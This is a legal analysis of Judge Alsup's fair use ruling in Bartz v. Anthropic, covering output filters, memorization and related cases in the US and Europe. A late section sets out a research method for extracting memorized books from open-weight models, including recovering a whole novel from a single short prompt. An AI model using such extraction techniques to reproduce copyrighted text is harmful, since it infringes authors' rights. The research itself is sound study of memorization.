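# Judge William Alsup on AI outputs, memorization and output filters in Bartz v. Anthropic

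## The lawsuit and the claim it did not make

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is a copyright lawsuit in which three authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, for copying their books without permission. On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on those books was fair use, the defence in US copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying. The authors never alleged that Claude gave any user an infringing copy of their work, and Alsup cited that fact repeatedly in explaining his decision.

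The judge was William Alsup, who was a trial judge on the federal court for Northern California for 26 years, according to Eslinger's *'Best Judicial System In The World'* (2026). He retired at the end of 2025, and the case passed to Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, according to the Chat GPT Is Eating the World blog post *As Judge Alsup retires, Bartz v. Anthropic reassigned to Judge Martínez-Olguín* (2025).

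### The parties and the result

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic on 19 August 2024. The case covers four of Bartz's novels, two of Graeber's books and three of Johnson's. The three writers filed it as a proposed class action, meaning that they asked to represent other copyright owners whose books Anthropic had used in the same way. Two companies that hold some of the copyrights, one belonging to Bartz and one to Johnson and his wife, joined the suit later.

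Alsup described the copying in the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ("the order"). Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021, and within weeks one of them had downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. The company then took at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis and at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. In 2024 it instead bought millions of print books, had contractors cut off the bindings and scan the pages, and threw the paper away. All the copies went into a central "research library", from which engineers picked sets of books for training. Anthropic meant to keep the files forever, including those it had decided not to train on. The pirated collections held at least two books by each of the three authors, and the scanned collection held all nine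 books at issue.

Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but for the narrower reason that each digital file merely replaced a paper copy Anthropic already owned. Keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use, and he ordered a trial on those copies. The parties avoided the trial by agreeing to a $1.5 billion settlement, which still awaited final approval as of Reuters' *US judge considers Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of authors' lawsuit* (2026).

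### What the authors claimed and what they left out

The US Copyright Act gives a copyright owner several separate rights, including the rights to reproduce the work, distribute copies, and prepare derivative works such as translations and film versions. A plaintiff chooses which of these rights to sue on, and the authors chose reproduction.

The authors, represented by Lieff Cabraser and other law firms, made a single claim for relief in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* of December 2024. They accused Anthropic of infringing their rights by, "among other things", reproducing their books in the datasets it used for training. The questions they listed as common to the whole class were also about reproduction: whether it infringed, whether it was fair use, whether it did harm and whether it was wilful. The phrase "among other things" left some room for other theories, but the authors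 later ruled some of them out. In footnote 4 of the order, Alsup quoted their concession that their claims "are predicated on Anthropic's unauthorized reproduction" and that they alleged no infringement of the right to prepare derivative works. He did not decide whether this concession mattered for any copies inside the trained models, because Anthropic had not relied on it.

On the reproduction claim, the two sides mainly disputed how many uses Anthropic had made of the books. Anthropic said there was one, training, and that every earlier copy was a step towards it. The authors said there were at least two, because building a library was a separate use. In their brief, described in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz book authors oppose Anthropic's summary judgment motion on fair use* (2025), they argued that downloading pirated books needed a justification separate from training. Alsup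 agreed with them, which is why he could rule for Anthropic on training and against it on piracy.

The authors made no claim over Claude's output, the text that the service returns to a user. Some of their allegations came close to one. They complained that language models let anyone produce cheap competing books, citing a man who had used Claude and ChatGPT to produce 97 books in under a year and sold them for $1.99 to $5.99 each. They described copycat books that appeared on Amazon when the journalist Kara Swisher published a memoir. They also mentioned their own testing of Claude as one of several grounds for their allegations about which books Anthropic had copied. But Lieff Cabraser and the other firms reported no passage from Bartz, Graeber or Johnson that Claude had reproduced, and they did not ask the court to hold Anthropic liable for one.

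The omission was deliberate. On 30 January 2025 both sides gave Alsup a tutorial on how Claude works, which Daily Journal's *Authors v Anthropic* (2025) covered. Nelson's *Technology Tutorial* (2025), the slides that Justin Nelson of the firm Susman Godfrey presented for the authors, opens with the allegation that Anthropic "used copyrighted books without permission". According to the transcript that Anthropic (2025) quoted in its motion for summary judgment, a lawyer for the authors told Alsup: "This is not an output copyright infringement [case]." Anthropic wrote that both parties agreed on this point, and that the authors did not claim that Claude was "infringing in itself" either.

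The authors still used outputs in their argument, as evidence of harm to the market for books. At the hearing in May 2025, their lawyer argued that AI could flood the market with cheap knockoffs, according to the second-hand account in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup says he's leaning to accept fair use by Anthropic* (2025). That argument concerns competition from new books. To claim that outputs infringed their copyrights, the authors would have had to show that particular text from Claude copied protected expression from a particular book.

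It is unclear why the authors left such a claim out. Their lawyers gave no reason in the complaint or in the remark that Anthropic quoted, and they do not appear to have given one in public since. Alsup connected the omission to the filtering software around Claude, but that explanation is his own. The case was of a familiar type. *The AI Input Class*, by the legal scholars Nguyen and Porter (2025), uses the term "input" claims for class actions in which the plaintiffs object to training itself.

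### How a model can hold a book without showing it

Claude runs on large language models, programs that write by predicting the next piece of text. Training begins by splitting an enormous amount of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converting them into numbers. The model starts with random weights, the internal numbers that determine what it will write. It receives an incomplete passage and predicts how it continues. The training software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The lawyers at Lieff Cabraser compared this to a fill-in-the-blank quiz, repeated millions or perhaps billions of times. A second stage, fine-tuning, teaches the model to answer questions and follow rules of conduct. Anthropic wrote that at this stage it also teaches Claude to avoid outputs that could infringe copyright.

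Both sides described these mechanics in much the same way but disagreed about what the process leaves in the weights. Anthropic told the court that the weights record relationships among words and concepts, and that "the corpus itself is not stored in the model". It called memorization a defect that makes a model worse at handling new material, and said that it removes repeated text and randomizes some sequences partly to prevent it. The plaintiffs argued that a trained model keeps compressed copies of the books. In his order, Alsup counted those as the fourth kind of copy that training produces, after the working copy that engineers take from the library, a cleaned version without headers and page numbers, and a version converted into tokens.

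Two terms from computer science help separate this dispute from the question of outputs. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, defines memorization as the storage of some form of a training text in a model's weights. Extraction occurs when the model's output reproduces the memorized text, word for word or nearly so. A text cannot be extracted unless the model has memorized it, but a model may have memorized a good deal that nobody can extract. Extraction is therefore good evidence of memorization, while a failure to extract a text is much weaker evidence that the model has not memorized it.

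According to Cooper, researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before counting it as evidence of memorization. (Anthropic's average of 1.3 tokens per word gives nearly the same figure.) Shorter matches mislead for two reasons. Some phrases, such as Cooper's example "two cups on the table", are so ordinary that any competent model will produce them by chance. And sometimes the prompt already contains the text. If a user types out the first sentence of a Harry Potter novel and asks a chatbot to repeat it, the chatbot will do so whether or not it trained on the book.

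The 50-token minimum is a standard of scientific proof, not a legal test. It is meant to rule out chance as the explanation for a match, whereas a court deciding whether an output infringed would ask whether it took protected expression. Cooper also distinguishes memorization and extraction from market substitution, which depends on whether a copy is close and complete enough for someone to use it instead of buying the original. A long extracted passage may prove that a model memorized a book without being a substitute for it.

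In the case before Alsup, the authors said that Anthropic's models had memorized their books, but they did not say that any user had extracted one.

### The four factors, and how far the ruling reaches

A judge who considers fair use must weigh four factors that Congress wrote into section 107 of the Copyright Act:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the work that the defendant copied, such as whether it is fiction or fact;
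3. how much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part is;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

The first factor depends largely on whether a use is transformative, meaning that its purpose differs from the original's. The second tends to favour authors when their work is creative. For the third, judges ask whether the amount copied was reasonable given the purpose, so copying even a whole book can be reasonable. Alsup applied all four factors to each use separately. The U.S. Copyright Office's fair use index entry, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, lists the outcome as a "Mixed Result".

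| Factor | Training copies | Purchased books, scanned | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount used | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Market effect | Favours fair use | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Alsup reached these results on summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, which affects how to read the facts he recited. A judge may grant summary judgment only if there is no genuine dispute about any fact that could change the outcome. A dispute is genuine if a reasonable jury could find for the party opposing the motion. The judge therefore accepts that party's version of the facts wherever the evidence could support it, rather than choosing between rival accounts, and asks whether the other side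 still wins.

Anthropic had made the motion, so Alsup read the evidence in the authors' favour. The order "takes for granted" that each model had memorized its training books almost verbatim. Alsup also assumed that training would bring an explosion of competing books, and that a market for training licences could develop. He made no finding on any of these points. Anthropic had denied that its models store the books, and it could have offered evidence for this at a trial on that question. Alsup noted that if the authors had made a motion of their own, he would have had to read the record in Anthropic's favour instead.

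Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that Claude had memorized these nine books, so the order does not prove that it did. Because Anthropic won on training even with that assumption in the authors' favor, the ruling is stronger than it would have been if Alsup had first accepted that the models memorized nothing.

Alsup treated the absence of infringing outputs as something the authors had conceded. It was not an assumption made in their favour, since it hurt their case. Because the point was undisputed, he never had to weigh competing evidence about what Claude would write for a user determined to get a book out of it.

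The ruling also does not bind other judges. Alsup is a federal trial judge, and even his colleagues on the same court may follow his reasoning or reject it. Appeals courts make the binding law. *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025), by the law firm Skadden, places the order near the start of a long sequence, with appeals still to come and probably the Supreme Court after that. Within two days, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court disagreed with part of Alsup's reasoning in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar suit by authors. Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, but he took the threat to the book market far more seriously. *Open Books, Narrow Rulings*, a commentary by the law firm Sullivan, observes that he in effect sketched a stronger case for future plaintiffs, based on the market harm that a model's outputs cause.

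## How the order relied on the absence of infringing outputs

Alsup raised the subject of outputs a month before he ruled. At the hearing on 22 May 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Hints Anthropic's AI Training on Books Is Fair Use* (2025), he questioned the authors' claim that AI would damage the market for books and pointed to Anthropic's guardrails against verbatim outputs. The authors' lawyer warned of cheap knockoffs, but Alsup seemed unsure that these would be a harm and remarked on how much murder mysteries already have in common. He also asked both sides for further briefs on *Authors Guild v. Google*, the 2015 appeals court decision on Google Books.

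In the order, Alsup wrote of "other software" and "additional software" that filtered text, and did not use the word "guardrails." Journalists used that word to describe his remarks at the hearing, and Law360's *Anthropic Copyright Ruling May Spur More AI Licensing Deals* (2025) used it to describe the ruling itself. The word is broader because guardrails can include training a model to refuse a request, whereas Alsup described only software outside the model.

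### The passages in sequence

In his statement of facts, Alsup traced the books through Anthropic's systems as far as the trained models. He assumed that the models had memorized the books, and added that a finished model could have recited them if asked. But that, he wrote, "was as far as the training copies propagated towards the outside world". When Anthropic put a model into the public version of Claude, it added software that filtered both what users typed and what the model sent back. Alsup cited consecutive paragraphs of evidence from the authors' own expert, Zhao, for the memorization and the filters.

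Alsup wrote that, "as a result", the authors did not allege that Claude had given users an infringing copy or ever would. He accepted that Claude could help weaker writers produce books as well written as the authors' and in the same categories, but said it had created "no exact copy, nor any substantial knock-off".

Alsup returned to this point under the first factor, the purpose of the use. Anthropic had placed software between the user and the model "to ensure that no infringing output ever reached the users". He compared this to Google's limits on the snippets of text it showed from any one book.

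Google had copied millions of library books in full without the authors' consent and made their text searchable. It also displayed verbatim excerpts in response to searches, as the Authors Guild (2015) complained in its request for Supreme Court review. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, nevertheless found fair use. It reasoned that Google let everyone search the books while displaying only a small portion of each, according to a summary on JD Supra. In Alsup's account, the limits on excerpts kept a search tool "from devolving into a reading tool". If users could have pieced together whole books, Google would have been giving away the books rather than information about them. For Anthropic's case, Alsup took this to mean that a company may make complete copies internally if the public sees little or nothing of them.

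Alsup did not discuss one difference between the two cases. Google chose to show exact text and capped the amount, and an opponent can check a cap by running searches. Anthropic meant its filters to block all infringing text, and Alsup did not explain how they recognized it. The precedent still leaves AI companies some room for error, because Google won even though its users saw verbatim passages.

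Alsup also relied on outputs to answer another argument under the first factor. The authors argued that training was meant to memorize the creative elements of their books, which copyright protects, and not only facts and grammar. Alsup replied that the models had not reproduced those elements to the public. He compared Claude to a person who reads the modern classics, memorizes them and then writes in a blend of their styles, which is legal.

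Anthropic started at a disadvantage on the third factor, the amount copied, because it had copied entire books. Alsup applied the Google Books decision's rule that what matters is how much the copier makes accessible to the public as a competing substitute. Since nobody alleged any traceable connection between Claude's outputs and the authors' books, he found the copying "especially reasonable". The authors objected that Anthropic had picked their books as the strongest examples of good writing. Alsup answered that the benefits of training on strong examples "were not offset by revelations to the public" of any part of those books.

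Alsup used stronger wording under the fourth factor, market effect, where he wrote that the authors "concede" that training did not lead to exact copies or infringing knockoffs reaching the public. "If that were not so, this would be a different case," he wrote, adding that the authors could still bring such a case if the facts changed.

### The missing allegation and the untested filters

In these passages, Alsup treated several statements as interchangeable. The first is that the authors alleged no infringing outputs, which anyone can confirm by reading their complaint.

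Alsup also wrote that "[o]ur record shows the opposite" of infringing outputs, but the only evidence the order cites for this is Zhao's description of the filtering software. He mentioned no attempt by either side to get Claude to reproduce a book, although the authors had cited their own tests of Claude for another purpose.

The claim that the filters caused the absence of infringing outputs is the hardest of the three to establish. If a model could recite a book on request, as Alsup assumed, the filters may have stopped it. But Anthropic had also told him that it fine-tunes Claude to avoid infringing outputs, and Alsup set those later "steps refining the LLM" outside the case. The models may also not have memorized these nine books as thoroughly as he assumed, or perhaps nobody had used a prompt that would elicit the text. The evidence he cited does not distinguish between these explanations.

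Alsup did not need to decide whether Anthropic's filters worked, because the authors were not suing over outputs. He gave no figure for how often the filters caught or missed protected text, so his order is weak evidence that they work.

Alsup also declined to rule on whether it was fair use for Anthropic to copy books to build the filters, if it did so. Neither side had raised such copies. Software that blocks passages from a novel may need the novel's text, or something derived from it, to recognize a match, so the filters he credited with keeping the books from the public may have involved another use of the same books.

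### Whether the result depends on outputs

There are two ways to read these references to outputs. On one reading, Alsup was defining the scope of the dispute. He judged each use of the books separately, so an infringing output would be a further use that needed its own justification, and authors could sue over it without affecting the ruling on training. He reasoned this way about the books that Anthropic bought and scanned. If the scans led to further copying or distribution, the authors could sue over "those further copies", but the scanning would remain fair. Parts of his analysis of training also fit this reading. After describing how much the models had memorized, he wrote that "[r]egardless", the purpose of training was transformative. When he weighed the four factors together at the end, his paragraph on the training copies did not mention outputs.

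On the other reading, the result relied partly on the absence of infringing outputs. The law firm MBHB took this view of the fourth factor in *Pirates of the Claudeibbean* (2025), two days after the ruling. It wrote that the authors' decision not to allege infringing outputs, "whether a tactical choice or a practical one, really hurt them", because it left the court with no market substitution to find. Alsup's wording on the third factor also supports this reading, since he wrote that the copying was "thus" especially reasonable.

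Taking the outputs away from each factor in turn shows what Alsup would have had left.

| Factor | Reason that depends on outputs | Reason that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | The public saw none of the books' creative elements | Anthropic used the books to build a tool that writes new text |
| Amount used | The public received no part of the books | Training takes billions of words, so using any one book is about as reasonable as using the next |
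| Market effect | No copies or knockoffs displaced sales | Copyright owners have no right to a market in training licences |

Alsup's conclusion on the first factor would probably survive, because a tool for writing new text has a different purpose from a novel even if it occasionally reproduces a passage. His conclusion on the third factor is more vulnerable. He would still have had his argument about the volume of text, but the rule he borrowed from Google Books would have begun to count against Anthropic. The fourth is the most vulnerable, because a service that supplied whole books would directly displace sales. So the first reading is better for Alsup's view of purpose, and the second is better for the third and fourth factors.

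Alsup did not say how much copied text would have to reach users to change the outcome. The Google Books decision suggests that scattered fragments would not be enough, since Google showed fragments by design. The test he took from that decision was whether the public gets enough of a book to substitute for it.

### The objection that outputs are the wrong question

The Copyright Alliance, an advocacy group for copyright owners, thinks Alsup gave outputs too much weight. Its chief executive, Keith Kupferschmid, told Law360 that a different-looking end product matters when a court decides whether a work infringes, but that for fair use "that's not the relevant question". In his view, the court should ask whether the end result serves the same purpose as the copied works. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* argues that copying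 books for training immediately violates the owners' right of reproduction, and that this violation damages the market for the books whatever the model later writes.

Alsup agreed with part of this. He quoted an earlier decision by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above him, that intermediate copying may infringe "regardless of whether the end product of the copying also infringes". He also rejected Anthropic's suggestion that an exciting product excuses every "back-end step, invisible to the public", and he ruled against the company on its pirated library. So in his reasoning, non-infringing outputs were not enough for fair use. He and the Copyright Alliance disagree about whether training serves a different purpose from the books, and about which harms count.

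*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* is a good test of the objection, because the AI company lost even though its outputs did not infringe. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a rival search engine to answer questions in plain language. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves of the Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, wrote that Ross's contractor produced about 25,000 training memos (Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*). Each memo posed a legal question and answered it with four to six passages from court opinions, graded from great to irrelevant. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. The finished search engine answered users with passages from about ten million opinions,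 which are not under copyright, and never showed them a headnote. One of the questions presented on appeal, listed in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, described a search engine that "produced only non-infringing outputs".

According to Sag (2025), Judge Stephanos Bibas, who heard *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* in Delaware, at first refused to decide fair use on summary judgment. In February 2025 he changed course and ruled against Ross. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that he rejected the argument that Ross had merely converted the headnotes into "numerical data" behind the scenes.

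Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Third Circuit affirmed Thomson Reuters' win over Ross on 29 September 2026, in the first ruling by a US appeals court on AI training and fair use. Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and to compete directly with their owner. According to Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), the court accepted that the hidden training step "arguably" gave Ross a slightly different purpose. But both companies used headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, so the court found Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". It distinguished Google Books because Google's search tool had a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, whereas Ross meant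 to replace Westlaw.

This ruling supports the Copyright Alliance's main point and creates difficulties for Alsup's treatment of the third factor. If only the amount that reaches the public counted, Ross should have won that factor easily, since the public saw no headnotes. Ross had also taken less than a tenth of one per cent of them. The Third Circuit still counted the factor against Ross, which could have written its questions from the free opinions instead. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote, in a line Brinsa quotes. Alsup had accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models without these books, or any books, if it had spent more on writers, engineers and electricity. He excused the copying because it was reasonably, if not strictly, necessary. A judge who followed the Third Circuit might find that too generous.

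The order itself contains the best reply, because Alsup distinguished Bibas's ruling there, 15 months before the Third Circuit upheld it. Ross had used material from a tool for finding court opinions to train a competing tool. A closer parallel to Claude, Alsup wrote, would be a system that learned from opinions, briefs and law review articles and then produced new legal writing. He cited a 2014 decision, *White v. West*, in which Judge Jed Rakoff found fair use on facts that Alsup considered similar. On this account, Anthropic won where Ross lost because Claude does a different job from a book, while Ross's product did the same job as Westlaw. The absence of infringing outputs is part of the evidence that Claude's job is different.

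Some of Thomson Reuters' supporters accept that distinction. In *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors*, 15 legal scholars (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025) argued that intermediate copying is not automatically fair just because the output does not infringe. But they distinguished *Bartz* because generative AI "can write its own text and be put to myriad uses", while Ross's system had a single use. Montgomery-Reeves likewise noted that Ross's AI was not generative. Her ruling does not bind courts in California, but lawyers expect parties in the pending AI cases to test its reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

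The reply is weaker when a customer uses Claude to write a book. Alsup found that Anthropic valued books like the plaintiffs' because its customers wanted Claude's writing to be as compelling. A thriller written with Claude's help may infringe no copyright and still compete with Bartz's thrillers for readers.

### Competition from lawful works

Alsup assumed that training would lead to competing works and held that this made no difference. The authors' complaint, he wrote, was no different from a complaint that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works". In his view, copyright exists to encourage original works, not to shield authors from competition. Lawyers at the law firm Fenwick (Wakefield, Hayes and colleagues, in *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs Is Fair Use*) consider this consistent with Ninth Circuit precedent.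 In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), that court found it fair to copy video games to make compatible ones, even though the new games competed with the old.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria called Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren an "inapt analogy". He wrote that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" building a product that one person could use to generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He called the resulting harm market dilution and held that it can count against fair use even if none of the new works infringes. He ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had produced no evidence of dilution.

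The analogy fits the kind of competition involved but is weak on scale, because a school produces writers slowly and they must still write every book themselves. Alsup's position implies that scale is irrelevant, because if copyright does not recognize one lawful competing novel as a harm, it does not recognize a million as a harm either. The statute's wording partly supports Chhabria, because the fourth factor refers to the effect of the use on the potential market and does not require infringing copies to cause that effect. But his approach would also let authors use copyright against books that compete with theirs without copying anything from them.

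The two judges agreed that authors cannot count lost fees for training licences as market harm. Wakefield and colleagues report that Chhabria thought the argument for counting them was circular, because it assumes that the owner has a right to charge for the disputed use. Alsup also excluded lawful competition, which left only copies and knockoffs as possible market harm from training, and the plaintiffs had alleged none. Under Chhabria's approach, authors could still defeat fair use with evidence of lost sales, even if they could not get a single sentence of their books out of a model.

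## Whether a book memorized inside a model is an infringing copy

A company may hold a copy of a book inside a model even if no user ever sees a line of the book. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* said that Anthropic held such copies, and Alsup dealt with the point in a few sentences.

### Alsup's answer

Alsup took for granted that each finished model kept "compressed" copies of the books. He quoted a line from the authors' exhibits that the models memorized "A LOT, like A LOT". He did not analyse whether what the models kept counts as a copy under the Copyright Act, because on his reasoning it made no difference. If training "reasonably required making copies within the LLM or otherwise", he wrote, those copies had the same transformative purpose as the rest of training.

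He supported this with his comparison of the model to a human reader, and said it would be "unthinkable" to charge people each time they recall a book. The comparison is a good defence of learning from books but a weaker defence of keeping copies. Copyright law governs copies in material objects, and nobody treats a reader's brain as one. Model weights are also a computer file that a company can copy as often as it likes, whereas a reader cannot duplicate and sell her memory.

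A developer in a later case may also struggle to meet the condition that training "reasonably required" the copies. Anthropic had told Alsup that memorization is a defect that makes a model worse, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that training required it. Anthropic's best answer is probably that some memorization is unavoidable in training, and Alsup did not demand strict necessity. But developers can limit memorization, as Anthropic said it tried to do, and a judge with evidence about those efforts could ask whether they went far enough.

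### The argument that the model is a copy

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, give the fullest case for treating a memorized book as a copy. By their definition, a model has memorized a text if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that particular text. Memorization happens during training, and the model's later recitation of the passage is only a symptom of it.

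They were answering a view OpenAI put forward when *The New York Times* sued it. The newspaper had got GPT-4 to reproduce long stretches of its articles, and OpenAI replied that the *Times* had manipulated the model with "adversarial" prompts. On that view, the copying happens when a user types the prompt, and the user is responsible for it. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick infringes too, because anyone who measures it precisely enough and translates the number into English can find the day's lead article in it.

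Cowen's joke fails because the information comes from the measurer, who must already know the article to find the right spot on the toothpick. A user who types one sentence and gets back several hundred words of an article has not supplied those words, so they must have come from the weights.

Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that a model is a copy, in the copyright sense, of whatever it has memorized. The Copyright Act's definition of a copy supports this, because it covers any material object that holds a work in a fixed form from which people can perceive or reproduce it, if necessary with a machine. A music file, for example, is a copy of a song even though it looks like meaningless numbers until software plays it.

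Cooper and Grimmelmann do not conclude that the model infringes, and they take no position on how courts should decide the pending cases. Fair use is a defence for people who have made copies, and Google won on it after making complete copies of millions of books. So Alsup could accept everything they say about memorization and still rule for Anthropic, as in effect he did. But if they are right, an AI company has to justify the copy inside its model and cannot escape a lawsuit by saying that the model contains only statistics.

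### Rulings in Munich and London

Two European courts reached opposite results on this question within a week of each other in November 2025.

A regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had recited the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The judges held that the weights contained the lyrics and that storing them there was itself an act of reproduction. They also held that Germany's text and data mining exception did not apply, because it permits copying for analysis but not lasting storage of the works. OpenAI's appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026). Tageblatt's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026) reported that GEMA had by then won a second case in the same court, against the music generator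 Suno, and that a central question was again whether the AI stores the songs. That judgment is not final either.

German law has specific exceptions to copyright but no general fair use defence, so once the Munich judges found a copy in the weights, OpenAI had few ways left to excuse it. An American judge who also found a copy would still have to weigh the four fair use factors.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. After Getty withdrew other claims, the main copyright question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the United Kingdom. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decided the case on 4 November 2025 (High Court of Justice's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025)). She accepted that something intangible can be an infringing copy, as Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts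 in its secondary copyright infringement claims* explains, but held that it must contain a copy. *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025) quotes her finding that Stable Diffusion's weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy".

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Munich judges considered lyrics that the model had reproduced in its output. Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion stores its photographs, according to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty argued instead that the model was an infringing copy because of how Stability had made it. Smith therefore never had to decide whether a model that has memorized a particular work is an infringing copy of it.

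She gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 and called the issue a pure question of law (Popple and Acton, 2026). *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, a post on the copyright blog IPKat, disputes that description because her decision also rested on Getty's concessions and on findings of fact, including some about memorization. Getty was due to argue the appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

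### How much models memorize

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how close real models come to the near-complete memorization that Alsup assumed. The researchers tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 200 books from Books3, the pirated collection that Anthropic had also downloaded. They picked 100 of the books at random and chose the rest to include bestsellers, obscure titles and books by the plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

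The researchers divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, starting a new passage every ten characters. *The Great Gatsby* yielded about 27,000 passages. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

One in a thousand is a high bar because the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of 0.9, the chance of getting all 50 right is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so the passage comes out whole about once in 194 tries. At 0.99 per token, it comes out whole about 60% of the time. To reach the researchers' threshold, a model has to average about 0.87 per token, which almost never happens with text it has not memorized. As a check,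 the researchers ran Llama models on four books published after those models were trained, and only copyright notices and popular quotations met the threshold.

Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books, but some had memorized very large parts of certain books. The table shows the share of two books that the researchers could extract in 50-token pieces, counting pieces that a model had at least a 1% chance of producing and, separately, those it had at least a 50% chance of producing. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the Meta case.

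| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 1% | Same, 50% | *Sandman Slim*, 1% | Same, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B (Meta) | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models had trained on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data does not show that a model memorized it. A book's popularity seems to matter, perhaps because famous books appear in many places online, and the developer's choices seem to matter too. At the 0.1% threshold, the researchers could extract about 49% of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only about 4% and 6% from DeepSeek and Qwen models of similar size.

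An average would hide how much memorization varies between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of the passages in a random sample from Books3, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*.

Extracting a book in pieces required the researchers to supply real text before every piece, so they also tried to recover all of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B with a single prompt, "Mr. and Mrs. D". They had the model continue its own text 50 tokens at a time, and intervened only to insert chapter headings where it would otherwise have stopped. It produced nearly the whole 304-page book. The result scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

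The method needs a model's internal probabilities, so the researchers could not apply it to Claude, and the study gives no figure for the nine books in *Bartz*. But the study suggests that Alsup's assumption is wrong for most books in most models and close to right for a few. Cooper and colleagues also think this variation makes class actions poorly suited to memorization claims, because a court would have to examine each book and each model separately.

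### The 50 words in *Kadrey v. Meta*

The evidence in *Kadrey* seems to point the other way. According to the law firm Finnegan, Judge Chhabria found that Llama would not produce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even with "adversarial" prompts meant to make it recite its training data. Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit* reports that he called two of the plaintiffs' arguments "clear losers", including their argument that Llama could reproduce "small snippets" of their work.

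Both findings can be true. The most striking results for Llama involved books by J. K. Rowling and Orwell, who were not plaintiffs, and Cooper and colleagues likewise found little memorization of most of the plaintiffs' books. They also tested for passages of only 50 tokens, or about 37 words, so a model could reproduce much of a book in such pieces without ever producing more than 50 words at once. Longer passages are much harder to extract. Fifty words is about 67 tokens, and if each correct token has a probability of 0.9, the model will produce the whole passage only about once in 1,200 tries.

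Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, one of the plaintiffs' books, is an important exception. Longer prompts showed that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of it. The 50-word figure is therefore good evidence of how little text the parties' tests extracted from Llama at a time, but poor evidence of how much was in the weights. The output matters for market harm, and nobody would read 50 words instead of buying the book, but whether the model is a copy depends on what the weights contain.

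### When a company publishes the weights

Anthropic kept its models on its own systems, and Alsup stressed that users "interacted only with the Claude service". His reasoning does not settle the case of an open-weight model, which someone can download and run without a filter. He wrote in a footnote that the copies inside the models were "here used transformatively", and the authors had not sued over distribution.

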